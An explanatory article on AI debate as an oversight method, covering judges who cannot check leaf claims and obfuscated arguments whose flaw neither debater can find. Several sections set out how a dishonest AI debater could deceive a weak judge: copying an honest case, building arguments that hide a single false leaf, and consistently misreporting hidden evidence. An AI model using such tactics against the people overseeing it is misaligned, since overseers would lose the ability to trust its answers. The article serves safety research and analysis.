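# Unverifiable leaf claims and obfuscated arguments in AI debate

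## How debate lets a weak judge check a strong AI

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions that are too hard for their supervisors to answer. Two AI debaters argue for opposing answers. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a debater with a false answer will lose because its opponent can show the judge where the falsehood lies.

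That hope can fail in two ways. The dispute may depend on a factual claim that the judge cannot check, or a long argument for a false answer may contain a mistake that neither debater can find. Both failures stem from assumptions in the original proposal.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the problem of how a person can supervise an AI system. A person can demonstrate some tasks for the system to copy, such as picking up a block. A person can't demonstrate other tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can still tell whether the system succeeded. Supervision is harder when an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaws, but it might be wrong about them, and then someone would have to point out the flaw in the criticism. In a debate, this exchange continues until the remaining dispute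 is simple enough for the judge to decide.

### The rules of the game

Both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest, but saw that the two could then collude on a consistent lie, because nobody has a definition of honesty to test them against.

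The debaters learn through self-play, in which a system improves by competing against a copy of itself, as the strongest Go programs did. The system needs to debate only during training, and afterwards it can state its answer directly.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim is true, a debater does best by telling the truth, and self-play should teach it to do so. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical one that might hold in some settings and fail in others. Their evidence was slight: a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, some informal games between people, and a theorem about idealised debaters.

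"AI Safety via Debate" uses the running example of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side gives up because it sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind. The judge's feeling of certainty is a poor signal for when to stop, because it would have been wrong at least once along the way. Alice also may not switch from Alaska to Hawaii partway through. If she does, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

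### One path down the claim tree

An argument for an answer can be drawn as a claim tree, with the answer at the top, the subclaims that support it below, and further subclaims supporting each of those. At the bottom are the leaf claims, which nobody breaks down further and the judge must rule on directly. If every claim rests on ten subclaims and the tree extends five levels below the answer, it has 100,000 leaf claims, far too many for a judge to read.

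A debate visits very few of them. In a recursive debate, one debater breaks a claim into subclaims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this with the disputed subclaim until they reach a leaf. In the tree just described, this takes five choices. One path is enough to test the top claim. If the top claim is false, at least one of its subclaims must be false too (counting "these subclaims are enough to establish the claim" as a subclaim). An honest opponent picks a false subclaim at each level, so the path ends at a leaf claim that the judge can see is false. If the top claim is true and its defender has offered only true support, every path ends at a true leaf claim, whatever the opponent chooses.

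Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematical proof that is thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof is wrong and that its first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge doesn't understand most of the words involved, so Alice and Bob keep arguing until their disagreement comes down to a single inference. For example, Bob might argue that because forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that free functor is unique. Alice accepts the premises but denies the conclusion. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that the conclusion follows, and rules for Bob.

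Because Alice had to name the *first* mistake, she accepted everything before it and cannot switch her objection to another lemma each time Bob defends one. Irving and colleagues were still uneasy about the example. They asked whether people are good at checking inferences whose words they do not understand, and whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

Sequential arguments, such as long calculations, also fit into a tree. One debater states the result at the halfway point, the other says which half contains the error, and they repeat the process on that half. In about ten rounds, they can narrow a dispute over a thousand-step calculation to a single step.

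In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine a more everyday case, in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes a step that calls a library, and the writer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the version in use differs from the documented one. That is a leaf claim, which a person can settle by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

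### Soundness and completeness

Debate rules should be both complete, meaning that a debater arguing for a true answer can win, and sound, meaning that a debater arguing for a false answer does not win. A judge who rejected every argument would satisfy soundness but would be useless, because no true answer could win.

When the judge or the debaters act partly at random, both properties become probabilistic. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) expresses them as a requirement on the game's rewards, that whichever debater has the correct answer must have a strategy that earns it the larger expected payoff. This connects the mathematics to training, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. But the requirement is only that such a strategy exists, and training may not find it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*,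 use a related measure, the distance between the truth and the answer that wins when both debaters play as well as possible.

### The 2018 theorem

To find out how far a weak judge can reach, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm, H, that reads a statement and outputs true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Computer scientists use this as a rough standard for what is feasible, and they sort yes-or-no problems into classes around it:

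- P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- MA, for "Merlin–Arthur", is the variant of NP in which the checker may flip coins and may err with a small probability.
- PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

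Each class contains the ones listed before it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the NP example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check the 44,850 pairs in a proposed group, but nobody knows a significantly faster way to find such a group than trying every possible one. The P versus NP question, still open in December 2026, is whether a fast way exists. Most researchers expect that it does not, and that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

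The range of problems H can judge depends on the length of the debate. With no debate, H answers the question itself and can handle only problems in P. If a single AI system may show H a proof, H can handle NP. If a second system may then reply, the first wins only when it has a statement that survives every possible reply. In symbols, there is an x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) is true, where q is the question. In the simplest version of the vacation debate, for example, Alice wins if she can name a destination that Bob cannot improve on. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" and, as far as anyone knows, lets H handle harder problems. By the theorem, when the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom debate gives the right answer, provided both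 debaters play optimally.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can settle a debate. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 16. The true answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She must then split her count between the lower and upper halves of the range, and since the two parts have to add up to seven, at least one of them is wrong. Say she claims four primes below 8, which is correct, and three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice splits it into two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the first part. She then claims one prime among 8 and 9 and one among 10 and 11, and Bob challenges the claim about 8 and 9. Alice has to name the prime, and she chooses 9. To decide that Bob wins, the judge only has to check a few additions and see that 9 is divisible by 3.

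The same procedure works for all numbers up to 2ⁿ and takes about n rounds. If n is 300, the judge follows about 300 rounds of a dispute over a range of about 10⁹⁰ numbers.

The theorem was not a new discovery about computation. Its two-sentence proof relies on the textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of "there is" and "for all". Complexity theorists had studied arguments between competing all-powerful provers since the early 1980s. Irving and colleagues added the interpretation of the judge as a human supervisor and the provers as AI systems in training. They described the result as an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

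Later work models the human as an oracle instead of one fixed algorithm. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers any single question in one step, without showing how it reached the answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on this line of work, describes a researcher who wants to combine the existing studies on caffeine and learning. Most of the plan is mechanical, but one instruction is to leave out any study with clear methodological flaws, and deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement. The model treats each such decision as a question to the oracle. The debaters can predict the oracle's answers themselves, and the human time required is measured by the number of questions the judge actually asks it. Formal work on debate tries to keep that number small.

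### Two assumptions inside the theorem

The theorem assumes that the judge can decide every leaf claim. Irving and colleagues were free to choose H to suit the problem, so its verdict is correct by construction, but a human judge's verdict is not guaranteed to be correct. The last question in the prime-counting game is whether 9 is prime, which anyone can work out, but many disputes end in a fact about the world that the judge would have to observe. Irving and colleagues noted that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees the coin.

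Kovařík and Carey make the same assumption explicitly. In their simplest model, the debaters state basic facts about the world, and the judge can test one of them per debate. They leave lies about these facts out of the model, reasoning that the opponent would point out a lie and the judge could then test and penalise it. This reasoning fails if the judge cannot test the facts. People might also judge badly even after the debaters have narrowed the dispute to the simplest facts, as Amodei and Irving conceded in *AI safety via debate* (2018), the OpenAI web page that announced the proposal.

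The other assumption is that the debaters have unlimited computation. To play the prime-counting game optimally, Bob must know which half of the range Alice has miscounted, and so must know the true counts. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps, which is about 10⁴⁵ when n is 300, more than any computer could carry out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the assumption too strong. The reasoning about claim trees also depends on it, at the step where the honest opponent "picks the false one". A real debater may be sure that a conclusion is false, and so that some subclaim beneath it is false, but have no feasible way to tell which.

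If the debaters' computation is unlimited but the judge cannot decide every leaf claim, a debate can end in an unverifiable leaf claim, which a debater knows to be true or false but the judge cannot check. If the judge can decide every leaf claim but the debaters' computation is limited, the result can be an obfuscated argument, an argument for a false conclusion whose flaw neither debater can locate. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "solution to obfuscated arguments" and "good human input" as separate requirements, and a method that meets one may not help meet the other.

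## Leaf claims the judge cannot check

The code-review debate ended in a disagreement about which version of a library was in use, and a person could settle it by looking up the version number. Suppose instead that the program runs on a customer's server, which both AI systems can log into but the judge cannot. The reviewer says the server has version 2, and the writer says it has version 3. Neither can add anything that would help the judge, so the debate ends with two conflicting claims that the judge cannot check.

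The claim about the server is an unverifiable leaf claim because a debater knows whether it is true, but the judge cannot find out with the observations, time and tools the debate allows. If neither debater knew the version, this would be ordinary ignorance. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show good reason for it.

If the judge could look up the version but didn't, the problem would be a careless judge. Elasky (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found judges like this in an experiment on code and logic tasks whose answers a program can verify. In two of the five model pairings, adding a critic gave no measurable benefit over letting a single AI system argue unopposed. The judges in these pairings checked the answer far less often once a critic had spoken, and took the critic's disagreement as testimony. The critics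 were also about as good as the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so careless judging may not fully explain the result.

Whether a leaf claim can be checked depends on both the judge and the rules of the debate. Irving and colleagues considered questions too large to show to a person, such as whether a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky supports a theory about the early universe. They proposed that the debaters reveal small pieces of the picture, but said this works only if a revealed piece "cannot be a lie". The judge can check a leaf claim by seeing the piece itself, but has to take the debaters' word if they may only describe it.

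### Why a judge may be unable to check

Sometimes the judge cannot see the evidence. It may be a sealed document, a private laboratory measurement or data on a customer's server. The judge would understand it at once if someone produced it.

Researchers often deliberately give the debaters information that the judge lacks, because this kind of gap is easy to arrange. Irving and colleagues suggested doing this so that greater knowledge could stand in for better thinking, but it limits what an experiment can show. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a warning from Kenton and colleagues (2024) about experiments in which only the debaters can read a text, even when they may show the judge verified quotations from it. The gap between people and superhuman AI will probably include reasoning and creativity as well as facts, so a hidden text reproduces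 only part of it.

A judge may also see all the evidence and not know how to interpret it. If two radiologists disagree about whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour, an untrained judge cannot settle the question by looking at the X-ray, and learning to read X-rays would take years. Irving and colleagues thought a judge could still check reasoning that follows mechanical rules, as in their example about functors. But people often reason with complex concepts in ways that nobody has formalised. A debater who wants to use an unfamiliar method of reasoning must first convince the judge that the method is sound, and Irving and colleagues acknowledged that this might be impossible.

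Lack of expertise is a matter of degree. With more time, the debaters could break the claim about the shadow into simpler claims about tissue, X-rays and past patients, some of which the judge could check. The formal model in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* assumes that this is always possible, though it takes extra steps.

The judge may be unable to check a claim that a debater has learned from data when the debater cannot say why it is true. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know things: reasoning step by step, as in logic or calculation, and learning from many examples and generalising. They say debate is a way of verifying step-by-step reasoning, and one of them added in a comment that it "probably doesn't work very well" for knowledge gained by finding patterns in data.

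Barnes and Christiano give the example of a physicist who has worked through many problems and feels that one approach will turn messy and another will stay clean. The feeling may be reliable, but the physicist cannot turn it into an argument for a layperson. They think experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. An AI model trained on a large part of the internet might have a lot of this kind of knowledge.

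In *Writeup*, an earlier report on the same research programme, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe testing debate on physics puzzles. One question was about the odd behaviour of a slinky, a toy made from a long loose spring. Videos showed clearly what the slinky did, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find an explanation. The team dropped the question because they did not expect debate to work when a debater can say only that it has seen something happen. The debaters' knowledge came from observation, however, so a judge who could watch the video could check it. A pattern that a model has learned from millions of documents is harder to share, because no single document or video would show it to the judge.

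### The sealed letter

A debate can do little with a leaf claim that the judge cannot check, as a simple argument shows. The argument is original to this text, though economists have proved related results.

A sealed letter contains one number, either 40 or 60, and the judge thinks the two equally likely. Alice and Bob have read the letter, which the judge will never see. Alice argues for 40 and Bob for 60.

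Let A be everything an honest Alice would say if the letter said 40, including her reply to anything Bob might say. Let B be everything an honest Bob would say if the letter said 60. If the letter says 40, Bob is lying, but he can still follow B word for word. Likewise, Alice can lie by following A if the letter says 60.

| The letter says | Alice | Bob | The judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | honest, follows A | lying, follows B | A against B |
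| 60 | lying, follows A | honest, follows B | A against B |

The judge reads the same exchange in both cases, so the probability of choosing Alice, p, is the same in both. Alice is the right choice if the number in the letter is 40, and Bob is the right choice if it is 60. The judge's chance of being right is therefore ½ × p + ½ × (1 − p), which equals ½ whatever p is, so a cleverer judge would do no better.

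More computation does not help. An honest debater could use it to prepare a more elaborate case, but the liar has the same abilities and could prepare the case an honest debater would make if the liar's claim about the letter were true. A liar who finds a better strategy than copying such a case may win more than half the time.

The result is worse for training if the judge thinks one number is more likely than the other. If the judge gives 60 a probability of three quarters, the judge does best by siding with 60 every time. That is right three quarters of the time, which is no better than judging without a debate. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, debaters choose which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. A system trained to win over this judge would therefore learn to answer 60 even when it had read 40.

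The judge could instead refuse to let anyone win by relying on the letter. That would keep the debate sound but make it incomplete, because a true answer that depends on the letter could no longer win. Irving and colleagues would accept some of this: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." But they saw that debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know.

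Economists call statements "cheap talk" when making them has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff and the listener cannot verify them. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) considers a decision maker who chooses between two options after hearing from two fully informed senders with conflicting interests. If the senders' information is verifiable, the decision maker does as well as if fully informed. With cheap talk, no equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own) lets the decision maker choose correctly every time. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) adds that a second sender does not guarantee an improvement, because there is always an equilibrium in which the decision maker ignores one of the two.

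In the 2021 model, the decision maker can still learn something from cheap talk because both senders sometimes want the same choice. Debaters in a zero-sum game never do, so the judge in the sealed letter case learns nothing from cheap talk.

### What breaks the symmetry

The sealed-letter argument fails if the judge can observe something that is more likely when the letter contains one number than when it contains the other. Suppose the number is an engineer's recommended weight limit for a bridge, in tonnes. The judge cannot read the letter but can visit the bridge, where the posted limit matches the engineer's recommendation 80% of the time. A judge who sees a posted limit of 40 and believes it will be right 80% of the time. If three independent pieces of evidence, each as reliable as the posted limit, all supported 40, the odds in favour of 40 would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. The honest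 debater can help by telling the judge where to find such evidence.

The liar may also have to say something that clashes with a fact the judge can check. For example, Irving and colleagues built a website for a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Each debater may reveal only one pixel to the judge. Alice says, truthfully, that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit the eye is there, so he says that the picture shows a dog playing in grass and that the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice answers that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They go on until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice then reveals.

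Being able to reveal one pixel is enough to deter lies about any of them, because Bob can reveal whichever pixel Alice lies about and win. If he doesn't, he is admitting that she told the truth. Irving and colleagues played the game only informally, but they found it extremely difficult to lie when the players were skilled.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each digit. With randomly chosen pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. In the debates, an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and neither could lie about a pixel's colour. The liar had to name a false digit in advance and stick to it. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

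The liar succeeded mostly by passing off other digits as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because the rules allowed debaters to reveal only the digit's bright pixels. To prove that a 5 was not an 8, the honest debater needed to show a dark pixel where an 8 would have a bright one. The debater could see that pixel but was not allowed to reveal it, so the claim that it was dark was a leaf claim the judge could not check.

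Economic theory also suggests that a little evidence can be enough. *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (Lipman and Seppi, 1992) showed that interested parties may reveal everything they know even when they can prove very little of it. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) found that "surprisingly little provability is needed" when the listener knows that the speakers want different outcomes, as debaters do. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) builds in a similar condition, since the facts in its model limit which arguments a debater can make. In one illustration, a politician personally checks eight historical examples that the debaters submitted. The number in the sealed letter does not limit the arguments in this way, because Alice and Bob can each make the same case whatever the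 number is.

### Explaining a video game to a person from 1800

In 2022, the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Rohin Shah disagreed about how much a judge needs to understand. Hobbhahn imagined travelling back to 1800 and trying to convince a stranger that "Today I played Fortnite" (an online video game) was true, while an opponent who knew as much about the modern world as he did argued against him. The stranger would first have to accept that electricity, computers and the internet exist. Hobbhahn concluded that debate works only if a concept can be split into parts that the judge can verify in a reasonable time.

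Shah replied that the stranger does not need to understand any of these things. The full argument for them, built up from what a person in 1800 could check, might be a tree with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ claims, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a debate follows only one path through the tree. If the opponent denies that electricity exists, the path might end at the claim that two balloons rubbed on hair will repel each other slightly, which the stranger can test. (People in 1800 had no rubber balloons, but two glass rods rubbed with silk would show the same effect.) Shah agreed that debate would not work with a dog as the judge, because dogs' present abilities are below the threshold for a judge. People would also be below it if AI systems knew things that people could not understand even with unlimited time.

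Hobbhahn accepted the point in principle but doubted that it would work in practice for questions that would take generations to explain. Shah's reply deals with many leaf claims that seem to need expertise. Electricity, for example, is a general feature of the world and had the same effects in 1800 as now, so an honest debater can find an effect that the stranger can see.

The reply doesn't help the judge check the word "today". Hobbhahn noted that the traveller has to show both that playing Fortnite is possible and that they actually played it. Shah answered that the opponent must choose one of these claims to attack and cannot come back to the other. But a dishonest opponent would choose the second, which is about a particular event more than two hundred years in the future. Both debaters may know whether it happened, but nothing in 1800 depends on it, so no experiment with glass rods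 will reveal the answer. The judge cannot check the claim unless the traveller has brought a phone with a recording of the match.

A single leaf claim that the judge cannot check can undermine an argument tree of any size. When the honest debater is defending an answer, the liar chooses the path through the tree and can go straight to that leaf. When the liar is defending, the liar can build the argument on a false claim that nobody can check. The honest debater's best hope is to find another argument for the same answer that avoids the unverifiable claim.

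Hobbhahn also mentioned the question of how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from upbringing, which might take a multigenerational study to answer. If a debater knows the result of such a study but the judge can't see the study or any of its data, the judge could check the debater's claim about it in principle, but not before the debate ends. Shah's reply helps only if the judge can already observe some trace of the result.

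For knowledge absorbed from data, the outcome depends on whether the enormous tree exists and whether a debater can find its way through it. Shah thought that a person with a billion years could understand any concept an AI system has by studying each step in how the system arrived at it. Even if that is true, a debater that has learned a pattern without the reasons for it may not know which step to show the judge.

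### Why cross-examination does not help

Barnes and colleagues added a rule to debate, called cross-examination, that looks as though it might catch a liar even without outside evidence. A debater may question a copy of its opponent that was saved earlier in the debate and has no record of what has happened since. The judge does not see the questioning, and the questioner may ask the same question perhaps ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful.

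Barnes and colleagues introduced the rule because dishonest debaters kept exploiting ambiguous words. In one of their puzzles, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that does not make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater switches between these meanings depending on which part of the argument is under attack.

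A copy saved just after the argument can't do this, because it has no information about which part the honest debater will attack. If it answers that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If it answers that the air is included, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

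In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose "yes" answers have proofs so long that checking them takes exponential time. A judge could never read such a proof, so without cross-examination a liar could keep changing the details of the unread parts. Questioning copies of the liar forces it to settle on one version. Like the 2018 theorem, this result assumes debaters with unlimited computation.

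Cross-examination therefore tests whether a debater's story stays the same, not whether it is true. Suppose the letter says 40 and Alice questions ten copies of Bob, who has claimed that it says 60. All ten say 60, just as ten copies of an honest Bob would if the letter did say 60. Bob does not need to change his story, because the judge cannot check any part of it.

Even if the letter were longer, Bob could keep the real text and change only the number. His copies would then agree on every word, and he would be caught only if the new number contradicted something else in the letter. The extra length would help Alice more if Bob made up a completely different text. She could ask each copy for the third word on page seven, and copies that had to invent the word separately would disagree.

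Alice might try questioning a copy of Bob saved before Bob chose which answer to defend, hoping the copy has no reason to lie yet. This fails if training has produced a system that always reports 40 as 60 and 60 as 40. Its answers would be consistent at every point in every debate, so a judge who never sees inside any letter could not tell it from an honest system.

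## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

In the sealed-letter case, Alice knew which of Bob's statements was false but could not prove it, so letting the judge open the letter would have settled the dispute. An obfuscated argument would remain unresolved even if the judge could check any leaf claim the debaters pointed to, because the honest debater doesn't know which one to choose.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives an example from programming. A programmer submits a change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function probably has many bugs, but a reviewer can't say where they are, and the programmer probably can't either.

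Barnes and Christiano described the problem in 2020, after testing debate with human debaters and judges. They worried about arguments so large that nobody is likely to find the few flawed steps that make them invalid. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false but not where the flaws are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Irving and others had already pointed out that debate might fail when playing well takes more computation than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano then observed that a dishonest person arguing in ordinary language can often create this situation on purpose. UK AISI's safety case sketch names obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to produce the verdict a judge would reach after reading the whole claim tree.

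### A number with no factor in sight

A calculation can prove that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If an odd number N is prime, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't show that its factors are 7 and 13.

Some composite (non-prime) numbers pass this simple test, but a refinement of it, the Miller–Rabin test, is reliable and fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Factoring numbers that large is much harder. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for an ordinary computer, and RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

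Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate obfuscated arguments with the gap in difficulty between testing whether a number is prime and finding its factors. Suppose N is the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long, and Bob claims that N is prime. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so Bob divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Alice has run the Miller–Rabin test, so she knows that N is composite and that one of these claims is false, but not which one. To win, she must choose the right range, then the right half of that range, and so on for about 1,000 rounds. If she chooses wrongly even once, all of Bob's later claims are true.

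In each leaf claim of this debate, Bob asserts that one particular number does not divide N, which the judge can easily check by division. But if Alice guesses at each round, her chance of reaching the factor is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

The argument works as long as neither debater can factor this number in the time they have. Bob doesn't need to know the factors, and nobody needs to have proved that factoring is hard in general. If the debaters could factor the number, Alice would go straight to the right range. The next generation of AI systems may therefore easily find a flaw that the previous one could not.

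Barnes and Christiano's version uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. They doubted that this particular argument would make a real debate fail. The honest debater relies on a proof that the primality test works, and might persuade the judge that an error in that proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The liar's failure to find an error would then be evidence that the proof is sound, even though the honest debater's failure to find a factor is not evidence that RSA-2048 is prime.

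### One false leaf among 1,024

The factoring example relies on a problem that mathematicians already believe is hard. Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic that requires only statements whose truth the debaters don't know.

In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose a liar defends a false claim, F. The liar picks a statement A that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false, and makes two subclaims, "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Since F is false, exactly one subclaim is false. If A is true, the false one is "if A, then F", and if A is false, it is "A". A debater who doesn't know whether A is true cannot tell which subclaim to attack.

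The liar can split each subclaim again in much the same way. To defend "A", the liar picks a new uncertain statement, B, and claims both "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". The liar defends "if A, then F" with another new statement, C. The argument now has four leaf claims, and the false one depends on facts that neither debater knows:

| A is | The other statement | The false leaf claim |
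|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | If B, then A |
| false | B is false | If (if B, then A), then A |
| true | C is true | If C, then (if A, then F) |
| true | C is false | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |

Each row has a probability of one quarter. Another round of splitting doubles the number of leaves, but still only one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves, each equally likely to be the false one. A recursive debate visits only one leaf, so it exposes the liar on average once in 1,024 debates. A judge would have to check 922 leaves to have a 90% chance of finding the flaw. The liar has to make only the ten splits along the path the debate follows. With twenty rounds of splitting, the liar makes twenty splits and the tree has more than a million leaves.

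The construction models how a flaw can be spread thinly, but it omits a real debate's need for leaves that are easier to judge than the original claim. A leaf such as "if B, then A" is not obviously easier, although the leaves in the factoring example are simple.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the honest debater as doing no better than random guessing. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* reaches the same conclusion in its formal model, where the debaters have shortcuts that answer some questions in a single step. A liar can build an argument entirely from questions the shortcuts can't answer. If exactly one of the liar's answers is wrong, the honest debater has to check every step, and recursive debate no longer saves any work.

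Better debate rules cannot always avoid this cost. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support it. A debater says that 50 of them do. One bad paper among the 50 would overturn the majority, so the opponent has to check all 50. They also prove that, under any rules that treat human judgement purely as an oracle, the number of questions needed to find the flaw grows at least in proportion to the number of leaves when every subclaim is essential and no sturdier argument is available.

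### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano's recipe for arguments in ordinary language resembles the one in logic. The liar looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantive enough that assuming it when it is false makes the answer easier to defend. The liar argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, either the liar is defending something true, or the liar has made so many false assumptions that the false answer is easy to support.

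They drew the recipe from debates between people on physics puzzles, such as the one about the iceberg with an air bubble. Most of the puzzles came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of simple questions with counterintuitive answers, according to Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The researchers and their associates did much of the debating themselves, with help from paid contractors. Barnes and colleagues explained in their earlier report that they worked mostly within the team, rather than with outside debaters and judges, so they could improve the rules quickly.

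The team had tried recruiting judges through Positly, an online service that finds participants for studies, but the judgements were poor, partly because some judges were inattentive or reasoned badly. The team then wrote a screening test. To pass, candidates had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and miss at least one question on a physics quiz that was much easier than the debates. The physics requirement kept out people who might have solved the puzzles without the debaters' help.

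The team also had to adapt procedures designed for AI systems to human debaters. It couldn't save a copy of a person for cross-examination, so one of its solutions was to bring in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate to answer questions about what the debater had meant.

Barnes and Christiano published claim trees for dishonest answers to three puzzles: the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each point in a tree is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answer is supposed to follow from the dishonest answers to the questions below it. The flaw can be a dishonest answer that is clearly worse than the honest one, or a point where the answers below do not support the answer above. They found no easy way to locate the flaw except by looking at every point. At the early branches, they could not tell which half of the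 tree contained it.

As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument of this kind for every physics question in the study and make it indistinguishable from an honest one. Debaters also used the tactic in debates without a tree structure, but it was harder to tell how much it helped there, because a dishonest debater could also be vague, change the subject or deliberately misread the opponent.

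These results show that skilled people could build such arguments, but not how often the arguments would win. Barnes and Christiano gave no success rate, and the people who judged the flaws hard to find were largely those working on the problem. When a reader asked whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if those experts could find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". The same reader noticed that in the puzzle about the ball, the honest debater had doubted every part of the argument equally, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

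### What the judge sees

A judge has trouble telling an obfuscated argument from a sound one because a dishonest debater can attack the sound argument with the same words an honest debater uses against the obfuscated one: "I can't tell you which step is wrong, but I'm sure that one of them is." In both debates, the argument is long, one debater says a flaw is too unlikely to worry about, and the other says a flaw is likely enough to justify rejecting the argument. Checking a step rarely helps the judge distinguish the two, because every step of the sound argument is correct and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one.

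Honest arguments can also be long and fragile, so these traits don't show which debater is lying. Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two honest claim trees, and each already had around 30 points with less than half of it expanded. The honest and dishonest debaters often disagreed only slightly about the leaf claims. The largest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge. If an argument has 60 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that they are all right is only about 55%.

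A judge might instead ask whether the argument matches the debater's actual reasons for believing the answer. A liar's argument won't match, but an honest debater's may not either. Someone who reached an answer by intuition or a familiar shortcut has to replace that reasoning with steps the judge can follow, and those steps may look nothing like how they originally reached the answer.

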